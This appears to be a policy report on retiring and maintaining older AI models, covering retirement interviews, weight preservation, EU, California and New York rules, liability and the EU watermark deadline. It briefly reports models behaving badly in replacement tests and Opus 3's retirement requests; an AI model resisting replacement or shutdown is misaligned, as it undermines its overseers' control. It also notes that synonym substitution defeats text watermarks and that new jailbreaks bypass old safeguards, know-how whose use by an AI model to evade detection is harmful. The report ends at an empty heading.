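Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview were generally neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. In response, Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for people moving between models.

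The page would be useful whatever one thinks about model welfare, because some people grieve for retired models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that users held for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025, which ended with a mock ritual to resurrect it. After the reaction to GPT-4o's removal less than two weeks later, Platformer concluded that developers should expect such attachment, though it had some sympathy with those who had dismissed the mourners as eccentrics.

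### The decision on Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and to API customers who apply for access. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic wrote that many users and researchers found the model unusually compelling. The company praised its honesty, emotional sensitivity and playful character, and said that when it came out in March 2024 it was the company's most aligned model, meaning the one that behaved most as its developer intended.

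In its retirement interview, Opus 3 generated a request to keep exploring subjects outside conversations with users, and Anthropic responded by suggesting a blog. The company planned to post a weekly essay from the model for at least three months. Staff would review each essay but not edit it, and would rarely block one. Anthropic acknowledged that the idea might sound whimsical and said the essays do not represent its views.

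Anthropic normally defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Claude Opus 3 is retired, but subscribers can still select it. Anthropic has not promised the same treatment for other models, because of the cost of serving each one.

### Arguments about preserving models

Anthropic has publicly promised not to delete its own models, which is the least that people campaigning for GPT-4o's return have asked of OpenAI. The Chinese technology site ITHome described their campaign in an October 2026 article, *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (roughly, "Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). A petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, and a later one asking OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research had 472. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release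 the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that lets anyone use them. If OpenAI would not decide on that yet, the coalition asked it to at least promise publicly not to delete the model. ITHome reported no response from OpenAI.

The request not to delete GPT-4o's weights is easy to defend, because storage is cheap and deletion is permanent. Releasing them is harder to defend, because OpenAI would lose control of the model. The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o as low risk on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings don't cover suicide, delusions or emotional dependence, which are the harms alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits.

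Anthropic acknowledges that the setting of its interviews, and the model's confidence that the interview is genuine, can bias the answers. Opus 3's answers included the phrase "at peace with my own retirement", but a model trained on human writing could produce that phrase whether or not it experiences any peace.

Future interviews may be even harder to interpret. Anthropic responds to the bad behaviour in its replacement tests partly by training models to react more positively to retirement. If the training works, models will answer calmly because they were trained to, so their answers will be little evidence of whether retirement harms them.

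The interviews are still a reasonable precaution. They cost little and would give Anthropic a record to examine if better evidence about AI experience emerged. Keeping a model in service costs much more, so model welfare alone is a weak reason to do it. The benefits to researchers and users are easier to establish.

User attachment can also be a reason to retire a model. Roon, the OpenAI researcher, thought GPT-4o was dangerous partly because it was skilled at pleasing people, and Anthropic has praised Opus 3 for its "uncanny understanding of user interests". The similarity doesn't show that Opus 3 is harmful, but a developer should check how a well-loved older model treats vulnerable people before keeping it available for longer.

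### Safeguards on a model that stays or returns

Anthropic's commitments cover weights, interviews and reports, but not the classifiers, system prompts and other software that protected the model while it was in service. When Anthropic extended access to Opus 3, it did not specify which safeguards would apply.

Anthropic gave a partial answer in its February 2026 risk report. Opus 3 was then one of the ASL-2 models, which had no real-time weapons classifier because Anthropic judged their abilities too limited to need one. That is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it does not establish how well a model from early 2024 resists recent jailbreaks or responds to a suicidal user. Anthropic can screen the API customers who apply for access, but it intends to grant access "liberally", and paying users of the chatbot need no approval.

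OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity raises the same problem, but out of public view. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests "through the standard API", so a customer with a private arrangement may still be using it. Developers must ask the sales team about this option. OpenAI's policy does not specify how long such access can last or whether OpenAI will update the model's classifiers during that time. A large customer could negotiate those terms in its contract, but the people using its product would have no way to know them.

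Some protections are part of the service and can cover several models at once. In June 2026, OpenAI added moderation scores to its two main API endpoints. Customers who ask for the scores can get a safety rating for both the request and the answer, and they decide what to do with the results. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with monitoring that can stop an agent's work for human review. OpenAI described the monitoring in its notes for the new model but did not specify which older models it covers.

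A developer that brings a model back after several years would have to rebuild much of the model's protection. A current text classifier could probably screen its conversations straight away, but a probe would need retraining or at least new tests. The developer would also have to test the model against jailbreaks invented since its retirement, because its resistance to them would not have improved in storage.

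Keeping a model's weights at least lets researchers run old and new attacks on the same model and measure how much protection a modern classifier adds. A developer could publish those results, along with a list of the safeguards in use, before reopening the model to the public. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to do so.

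## Which laws and commitments cover older models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to keep an older model's safeguards up to date, so any obligation has to come from a law or a separate commitment. Most of these laws and commitments apply when a developer releases a new model, when it substantially modifies an existing one, or for as long as it keeps a model available. Which of these conditions applies can make a developer more or less willing to repair an older model.

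### How the trigger affects repairs

Suppose a law requires a safety assessment that costs $500,000. A developer is considering adding the classifier from the earlier example, which costs $300,000 and would prevent $730,000 of harm in a year. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that adding the classifier counts as a substantial modification.

| What triggers the assessment | Cost of leaving the older model alone | Cost of adding the classifier | Difference |
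|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Substantial modification | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Continued availability | $500,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |

If only modified models need the assessment, adding the classifier costs more than the harm it prevents, so even a developer that cared about all of that harm might not add it. If every available model needs the assessment, the developer owes the $500,000 whether or not it adds the classifier. It can avoid paying only by retiring the model, and it probably will if the model earns less than $500,000.

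A duty triggered by release adds no costs for a model already released, but it makes the successor more expensive to launch. This gives the developer a reason to keep selling the older model.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government, and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One commitment was to develop watermarks or provenance systems for AI-generated audio and images. This commitment covers only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

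An image generator that was already public therefore didn't need a watermark, and the commitment didn't cover text. The wording also gave companies an incentive to delay, because a company that took two years to develop its watermark could release several models in the meantime and never have to add the watermark to them.

Where the July document referred to particular models, it also applied only to those more powerful than any then available. It listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL·E 2 among the models that new ones had to surpass. OpenAI arguably did more than it had promised when it added provenance metadata to images from DALL·E 3, which it had released the year before.

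### Older models under the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers older models and systems. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the article as it has stood since the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

| What was already on the market | Cut-off date | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
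| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates as above | Comply by 2 August 2030, even without a change |
| AI components of the EU's large border and policing databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

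The article also sets a much shorter deadline, 2 December 2026, for marking the output of older generative systems.

General-purpose models, such as the GPT and Claude models, can do many different tasks. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties apply to older models only if they are still available, and they take effect two years later than for new models.

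Few older hosted models will still be available when the delay ends. OpenAI plans to remove the last GPT-4o snapshots from its API in January 2027, more than six months before the deadline. By June 2026, Anthropic had retired all six of its models in the earlier service-life table that predate August 2025, although paying users can still select one of them, Claude Opus 3. Claude Opus 4.1 got no delay because its snapshot is dated three days after the cut-off. There is no sign that either company chose its retirement dates to avoid the law, but the delay lasts two years, and models often stay in service for little more than one.

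The deadline matters more for open-weight models, because developers often leave them online for years. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the EU's voluntary code exempts free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk from its documentation requirement, which applies to every other model distributed in the EU.

### Why high-risk systems may go unrepaired

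The rule for high-risk systems gives developers the strongest reason to leave an old product unchanged. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a company that lawfully sells one copy of a CV-screening system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same system afterwards without any of the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all of the obligations apply, including a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

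The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since a hospital that bought a lawful system shouldn't have to replace it immediately, and some older products would be very expensive to document years after they were built. But the regulation's explanation of which changes end the exemption doesn't exclude those that make a system safer. A company that discovers its CV screener marks women down could therefore face the full set of requirements if it retrains the model, but none of them if it leaves the model unchanged.

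How often this happens will depend on which changes regulators consider significant. A company could argue that adding a text filter around the model doesn't change its design. It is harder to argue this about retraining, which can alter every answer the model gives.

The EU could exempt changes that only reduce risk, but a regulator would then have to trust the developer that a change did nothing else. That trust could be misplaced. Chen and colleagues compared two GPT-4 snapshots, and the safer one was also less useful for some tasks. A fairer compromise might let the developer install an urgent safeguard immediately and finish the assessment within a few months.

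Systems intended for use by public authorities are excluded from the permanent exemption and must comply by August 2030, even if nobody has modified them. Their providers therefore can't save money by postponing repairs beyond that date.

### Bans that depend on missing safeguards

Two new bans in the AI Act, which apply from 2 December 2026, create the opposite incentive. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report.

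A developer can therefore make a risky image generator comply with the law by adding a good enough filter, whereas repairing a high-risk system can create new obligations.

It is less certain that the bans cover every older generator. They apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and in EU product law "placing on the market" usually means supplying a product for the first time. A company could claim that it first supplied its generator years ago. That would be a risky defence for a service that still accepts new customers, especially since a duty to correct reported misuse makes little sense if it ends on release day. Also, under Article 111, the exemption for older high-risk systems doesn't affect the Act's bans.

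### The EU code for the most capable models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law. For models released before August 2025, the legal duties that the code covers don't begin until August 2027.

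The code requires developers to carry out a full risk assessment before major decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating one, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes. It also contains duties for models that nobody has changed.

A signatory has to keep assessing a model while it is in use. It runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a date or a certain number of users. It also monitors the model through methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and searches of public forums. If the results are worrying, it has to widen the assessment or repeat it in full. If it then finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it.

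These developers also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer has to update it if it learns of anything that seriously undermines that explanation, including an incident involving a similar model, or a better test showing that the original assessment was wrong.

For example, a developer may have relied on training to make a model refuse questions about weapons. If, two years after release, researchers publish a jailbreak that defeats this training, the developer's explanation no longer holds, even though the weights haven't changed. The developer then has to assess the model again and reduce the risk. Of all the rules here, this one deals most directly with safeguards that weaken while the model stays the same.

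The weakness is that somebody at the company has to notice the problem and accept that it is serious. A fixed schedule would depend less on that, but the code's schedule mostly leaves out older models. Signatories have to update a model's report every six months only if the model is among their most capable. Even then, they can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. An older model normally leaves the schedule once its successor arrives.

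The code's rule on modifications is less likely to discourage repairs than the rule for high-risk systems. If a deliberate change undermines the developer's explanation of why the model is safe, the developer must complete a full assessment before releasing the change. A new classifier would normally strengthen that explanation. Retraining might weaken it, for example by making the model worse at recognising a user in danger, which would justify an assessment. The developer can also reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

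A signatory's duty to protect a model's weights from theft continues after the model is retired, until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company that keeps its retired models, as Anthropic has promised to, therefore keeps this duty. The duty may not last long, because the code exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model, and more retired models will qualify as open-weight models improve.

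### California and New York

California's main law on advanced AI is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

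The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. This gives developers an obvious reason to choose a narrow definition, although outsiders can read it and object. A narrow definition also has some benefit for older models, since it lets developers make small repairs without publishing a new report.

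The 10²⁶ threshold excludes many older models. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. Later fine-tuning counts toward a model's total, so adding safety training could in principle bring an old model under the law. For example, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the threshold if its developer used 2 × 10²⁴ more for safety training. Most safety training uses far too few operations to have this effect.

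SB 53 has one duty that applies to frontier models of any age. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A death counts if it results from a catastrophe, from someone stealing or tampering with the weights, or from loss of control of the model. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, as alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits, probably wouldn't qualify.

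The EU code is broader here. A signatory must report a death within 10 days if it establishes or reasonably suspects that its model led to it, even indirectly.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same triggers as SB 53 for its transparency reports, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the version that legislators passed in 2025. Enforcement begins in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

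New York has also given an office in its financial regulator the power to issue detailed rules. The office could specify which safety repairs count as substantial modifications, so that developers would have less reason to hesitate before making them.

The Act doesn't cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. This leaves a gap for older models, because a cloud company may go on selling one for months after its developer has stopped, and that company may have no duties under the Act.

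Another California law covers much older systems. The legislature's summary of SB 53 describes an existing requirement that developers publish information about their training data by 1 January 2026 for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The requirement covers systems publicly available to Californians, whether or not anyone has modified them. Lawmakers can therefore write rules for products already in use, but this is easier when the rules only require documentation, because a developer can describe old training data without altering the model.

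### What company safety frameworks require

At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks describe the tests and protections that developers plan to introduce as their models become more capable, so they focus on upcoming models rather than older ones whose safeguards have become less effective.

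Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regular review of older models. The company's policy calls for a new report every three to six months. The February 2026 report covered legacy models as well as current ones, and in August the company raised that report's risk estimate because of the classifier gap on its contractor platforms. A report that covers all the models in service can reveal such problems even when the models themselves haven't changed. But Anthropic can review an older model without testing it again, relying on results from the model's release if it believes they still apply.

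The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies mainly to new frontier models, updates that unexpectedly make a model much more capable, and major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. It sets no schedule for retesting older models that have not changed. It also focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself, so even regular reviews would probably have missed the emotional dependence that made GPT-4o controversial.

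SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and can't make materially false statements about doing so. If a company's framework promised to retest every older model each year, California could penalise the company for failing to. This makes existing promises more reliable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Child-safety commitments from April 2024 cover the maintenance of AI models as well as their development and deployment. Thorn, a child-protection charity, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit group, organised the commitments, and the companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Stability AI. Signatories agreed to assess their own models for the ability to generate child sexual abuse material and to add protections before hosting those models. They also agreed to keep responding to child-safety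 risks after release.

The commitment to act before hosting a model clearly applies to new models. For a model that a company already hosted in 2024, only the general promise about maintenance applies, and it sets no date for going back to older models. The EU's new ban is stronger because a regulator can enforce it.

### Liability for failing to update

A law can also encourage repairs by making developers pay for harm caused by failing to make them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

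A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the product is defective because it lacks a software update needed for safety and supplying that update was within the manufacturer's control. This rule suits hosted models well, because the developer can add a classifier for every user without asking them to install anything. With an open-weight model, the developer may escape liability if it published a fix and the person running the model ignored it.

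The directive doesn't require companies to issue updates, and a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. In a future case like those over GPT-4o, families would have to prove that the older model was less safe than the public was entitled to expect and that this caused the harm. Evidence that a newer model handled distress better wouldn't be enough on its own.

The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software updates, and whether it covers software has long been disputed. Nearly all the models discussed here will therefore start out under the older, weaker rules.

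A substantial modification can bring an old product under the new directive, because the law then treats it as a new product. Unless another product-safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned for, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Most repairs don't meet this definition, and a filter that only blocks dangerous answers shouldn't either. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems would be less likely to discourage repairs if it had a similar test.

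For physical goods, EU law looks at when each individual item went on the market, so two identical toasters can fall under different rules. A hosted model has no individual items, so courts will probably have to decide how this approach applies. If somebody subscribes in 2027 to a model released in 2025, a court could treat the service as an old product or as one newly supplied to that customer. The second reading would give developers much more reason to maintain older models, because each new subscription could make newer, stricter rules apply.

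In the United States, the rules vary by state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary, says a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after a sale. But it generally makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A company that does nothing can therefore face less legal risk than one that attempts a repair and gets it wrong. That approach makes more sense for a car that left the factory ten years ago than for a hosted model, which remains under its developer's control.

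## How older models met the European marking deadline

The EU's rule on marking AI output is a good test of whether developers will repair older models when the law requires it. The rule covers systems already on sale, even if their developers don't change them, and it gave those developers only four months longer to comply than developers of new systems.

### What the rule requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems entering the EU market from that day. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's briefing *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The extra time came from an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, six days before older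 systems would otherwise have had to comply (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

The delay depends on when the system went on the market, and a new system can contain an old model. On a plain reading, a company that launched a chatbot in September 2026 had to mark its answers from the first day, even if the chatbot used GPT-4o. Companies that put someone else's model into a product under their own name may also have to mark its output, according to GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (roughly, "EU widens its AI bans, with gigantic fines for breaking the rules").

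GeekWeek also reports that the rule excludes source code, messages that pass only between computer systems, some industrial uses, and tools that only do standard editing, such as spelling correction. Providers don't have to mark content made before 2 August 2026, though the EU recommends marking it where possible and justified. That recommendation has little practical effect for text, because a provider would have to reword a finished text to watermark it.

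The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique, but the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out methods that companies can adopt voluntarily. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to Loyens & Loeff, signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are good enough. According to OpenAI, the code doesn't require a watermark in code snippets or in answers shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Many ordinary chatbot replies can therefore go without a watermark, whatever the age of the model.

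A provider that ignores the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes. This changes the earlier calculation of when a retrofit pays. If p is the chance of a fine and F is its size, the developer's test becomes:

s × h × N + p × F > C

The fine doesn't shrink as a model loses users. If a watermark cost €300,000 to add and the fine would be €15 million, a 2% chance of a fine would justify the work even for a model with hardly any requests left.

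### Anthropic's older models

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026. In August, its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) promised watermarks for older models "over the coming months". The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, so Anthropic could add it without retraining the models.

Three weeks before the deadline, Anthropic had not finished adding marking to its older models. Its public table shows which models have watermarks in text from its own services, watermarks in text from partners' clouds, and signed metadata in files. On 10 November, the table listed only one of these for each of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it did not include Opus 3. By 3 December, it listed all three for the first four models and included Opus 3, with text watermarks and file metadata on Anthropic's own services.

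At least ten Claude models released before August 2026 now carry marks. Besides those five, they include Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic watermarked Opus 3 more than two and a half years after releasing it in early 2024. The one apparent gap is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic deprecated in June without setting a retirement date. It isn't in the table, and Anthropic hasn't explained whether it is exempt, unavailable in the EU or unmarked.

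Except for Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, text from these ten models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k setting. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a low temperature removes the randomness that SynthID-Text needs. Anthropic's October API version no longer accepts these settings, so the problem probably affects mainly customers who haven't updated their software, and these customers are also the most likely to be using an old model.

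Anthropic extended the marking during Sonnet 4.5's last weeks, although it could have left the model unmarked on the API, where it was due to retire on 30 November, two days before the deadline. Any marks it added to the API version after 10 November could have been in use for at most 20 days.

This was still worth doing, partly because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so Sonnet 4.5 may remain available on their clouds after Anthropic withdraws it. Anthropic was also adapting the watermark for Haiku 4.5, which is still active, and much of that work may have carried over. Opus 4.5 also got the full set of marks, although its planned retirement on 22 January 2027 was only 51 days after the deadline.

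Anthropic's retirement dates also look ordinary. Sonnet 4.5's notice period and time in service were similar to those of earlier models. The only other Claude model known to have left the API during the transition period was Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired on 5 August, nearly four months before the marking deadline. Neither case suggests that Anthropic retired a model to avoid the marking work.

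The watermarks apply worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". A customer in Brazil who chose Opus 4.5 in 2025 now gets watermarked text because of a European law. This doesn't break Anthropic's promise not to change a snapshot's weights, since the company had always reserved the right to change the sampling software. But customers can't assume that a fixed snapshot will always produce text in exactly the same way.

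### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI had already considered watermarking ChatGPT's text and decided against it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that the decision followed a company survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if OpenAI added a watermark. In early September 2026, a month after the rule took effect for new systems, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance still listed watermarks only for images and audio.

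On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark, which OpenAI says it is adding to comply with EU law. That is much better evidence of the law's effect than a date near a deadline, because the company had declined to add a text watermark when it didn't have to.

The watermark, called textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, on every subscription plan. OpenAI said in October that the rollout would take some weeks, and by 26 November its help page described ChatGPT's text in the EU as watermarked. OpenAI lists the products covered but not the models. Older models in ChatGPT presumably get the watermark too, but a user who selects one can't confirm it.

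Text watermarks are off by default in OpenAI's API. Customers anywhere in the world can turn them on for a project or a whole organisation. They can see which models support watermarks on their settings page, but OpenAI doesn't publish the list on its help page. On Microsoft's Azure, coverage varies by model, and OpenAI directs customers there to Microsoft for details.

This leaves GPT-4o without a confirmed watermark. Its last two snapshots stay in the API until 14 January 2027, 43 days after the deadline. GPT-5 and o3 are in the same position until 11 December. OpenAI can argue that the company selling an app to the public is the provider of that system and must decide how to mark its output. This is a serious argument because the law puts duties on such companies.

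But an optional watermark works badly for the apps that most need it. A company that stopped maintaining its GPT-4o app a year ago is unlikely to notice a new setting. Anthropic's watermark covers a similar app without anyone having to turn it on. OpenAI customers who do turn on the watermark can't easily check that it works, because they need separate approval to use the text detector, and OpenAI reserves that approval for researchers and similar institutions.

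### How well OpenAI's watermark works

Search Engine Journal reports OpenAI's own test results, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text:

| Text tested | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, subjects such as psychology | About 80% |
| 400 tokens, subjects such as psychology | About 95% |
| 400 tokens in a separate editing test, unedited | About 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
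| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Detection was much lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of wording. It also varied by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and tested the answers. The detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. OpenAI says it can strengthen the watermark where detection is weak, and did so in this test for languages below 60%.

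These results show that someone who wants to hide the origin of a text can do it in a few minutes with a thesaurus. That doesn't mean OpenAI has failed to comply, because the law requires marks to work only as well as current technology reasonably allows. A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for a tool that people might use to accuse others. If a university checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, the detector would wrongly flag about 100. This risk of false accusations supports OpenAI's decision to restrict access to the detector.

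OpenAI reports that the watermark made no meaningful difference to benchmark scores on Astra, its latest frontier model at the time. Earlier trials in ChatGPT also showed no change in thumbs-down ratings. Neither result shows that the watermark is harmless on GPT-4o, which OpenAI may not have tested.

### OpenAI's image models and the day before the deadline

According to OpenAI's November help page, API outputs carry its signals "except for models planned for imminent deprecation", with gpt-image-1, gpt-image-1.5 and the video model sora-2 named as exceptions. OpenAI's June schedule gave shutdown dates of 24 September for sora-2 and 23 October for gpt-image-1. By 18 November, neither was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. gpt-image-1.5 was still listed to shut down on 1 December, one day before the marking deadline.

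OpenAI may have chosen the shutdown date to avoid the marking duty. It gave notice on 2 June, so a full six months would have ended on 2 December, the day the duty began. It gave GPT-5 exactly six months, from 11 June to 11 December. But OpenAI had also given two days less than six months' notice for the image models DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, from 14 November 2025 to 12 May 2026, when no such deadline was near. The regulation that set the December date is dated 8 July, five weeks after the notice, though OpenAI may have known about the proposal earlier.

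OpenAI hasn't given a reason for the date, so there is no good evidence that the deadline caused these shutdowns. The exception shows that OpenAI used a coming retirement as a reason not to add a safeguard. That decision was lawful and probably sensible, as long as the models were retired on schedule. But the images people made with gpt-image-1.5 in November have no watermark, and retiring the model doesn't add one.

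The newer gpt-image-2 was on sale before August and will stay in the API until 10 February 2027. OpenAI doesn't name it among the exceptions, so its images are probably marked. However, OpenAI introduces the list of exceptions with "including", so the list may be incomplete, and gpt-image-2 is also being retired.

### Google's forum replies

Google says the text from its Gemini API has a watermark. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone replying on Google's behalf first said that API text had no watermark and that Google wasn't planning one. In August, the same person apologised and corrected the answer. The correction also covered Google AI Studio and Antigravity, a coding tool.

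The customers asking were small businesses that had to prove compliance. One makes a game with scenes generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and another provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. They wanted to rely on Google's watermark, and several people in the thread said the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 allow this. These customers read the guidelines as also requiring the watermark to be detectable.

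Google's answers would not have helped the customers much. Google doesn't publish when it added the watermark to individual models. A later reply referred the customers to a Google Cloud resource centre for official documents and warned that forum replies were not legal advice. No public tool can check text from hosted Gemini models. Google is developing text support for a detection service on its cloud but has given no release date.

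Every older Gemini model may therefore have met the deadline, but customers have almost no way to verify this. Earlier researchers had found no sign of a watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, so if Google's August statement is right, it must have turned the watermark on later. Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved organisations use their text detectors, but those organisations can at least test a sample.

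Google also planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 1 December. It would not have needed to do this to meet the marking rule if the older model's text was already watermarked.

Companies that run open-weight models themselves have to add their own marks. Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text lets them do this with their own secret keys and detector, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software. No single developer controls these systems, so it is hard to find out how many had a watermark by 2 December.

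### What happened to each model

The table covers the main older models on sale on 2 August 2026. The dates are the ones developers scheduled, and "marked" is the developer's own claim, which outsiders have not confirmed.

| Model | Outcome by the deadline | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 | Marked | Text and files, worldwide |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Marked | Text watermark unreliable with changed sampling settings |
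| Claude Opus 4.5 | Marked | Same weakness; retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Marked and retired | Same weakness; left Anthropic's API on 30 November |
| Claude Opus 3 | Marked | Same weakness; Anthropic's own services only |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Retired | 5 August |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Deprecated, but with no retirement date |
| Text models in ChatGPT | Marked in the EU | OpenAI doesn't list the models |
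| GPT-4o in the API | Still served without a confirmed mark | Optional watermark, if supported; shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5 and o3 in the API | Still served without a confirmed mark | Optional watermark, if supported; shutdown on 11 December |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1 in the API | Retired | 23 October |
| sora-2 and gpt-image-1 | Retired | 24 September and 23 October; excepted from marking |
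| gpt-image-1.5 | Retired, if OpenAI kept to its schedule | 1 December; excepted from marking |
| gpt-image-2 | Probably marked | Not named as an exception; shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in the API | Replaced, if Google kept to its schedule | Requests go to a newer model from 1 December |
| Other older Gemini models in the API | Unknown for each model | Google says API text is watermarked but gives no list |

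Anthropic has the best record on marking older models. It added marks to nearly every older model it still offered, including two it was about to retire. OpenAI has added the text watermark to the products it runs itself, but leaves marking API output to its customers. The difference may be partly because Anthropic cannot limit its watermark to one region, and a company that has to mark text everywhere has less reason to let each customer turn the watermark on or off.

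### Enforcement so far

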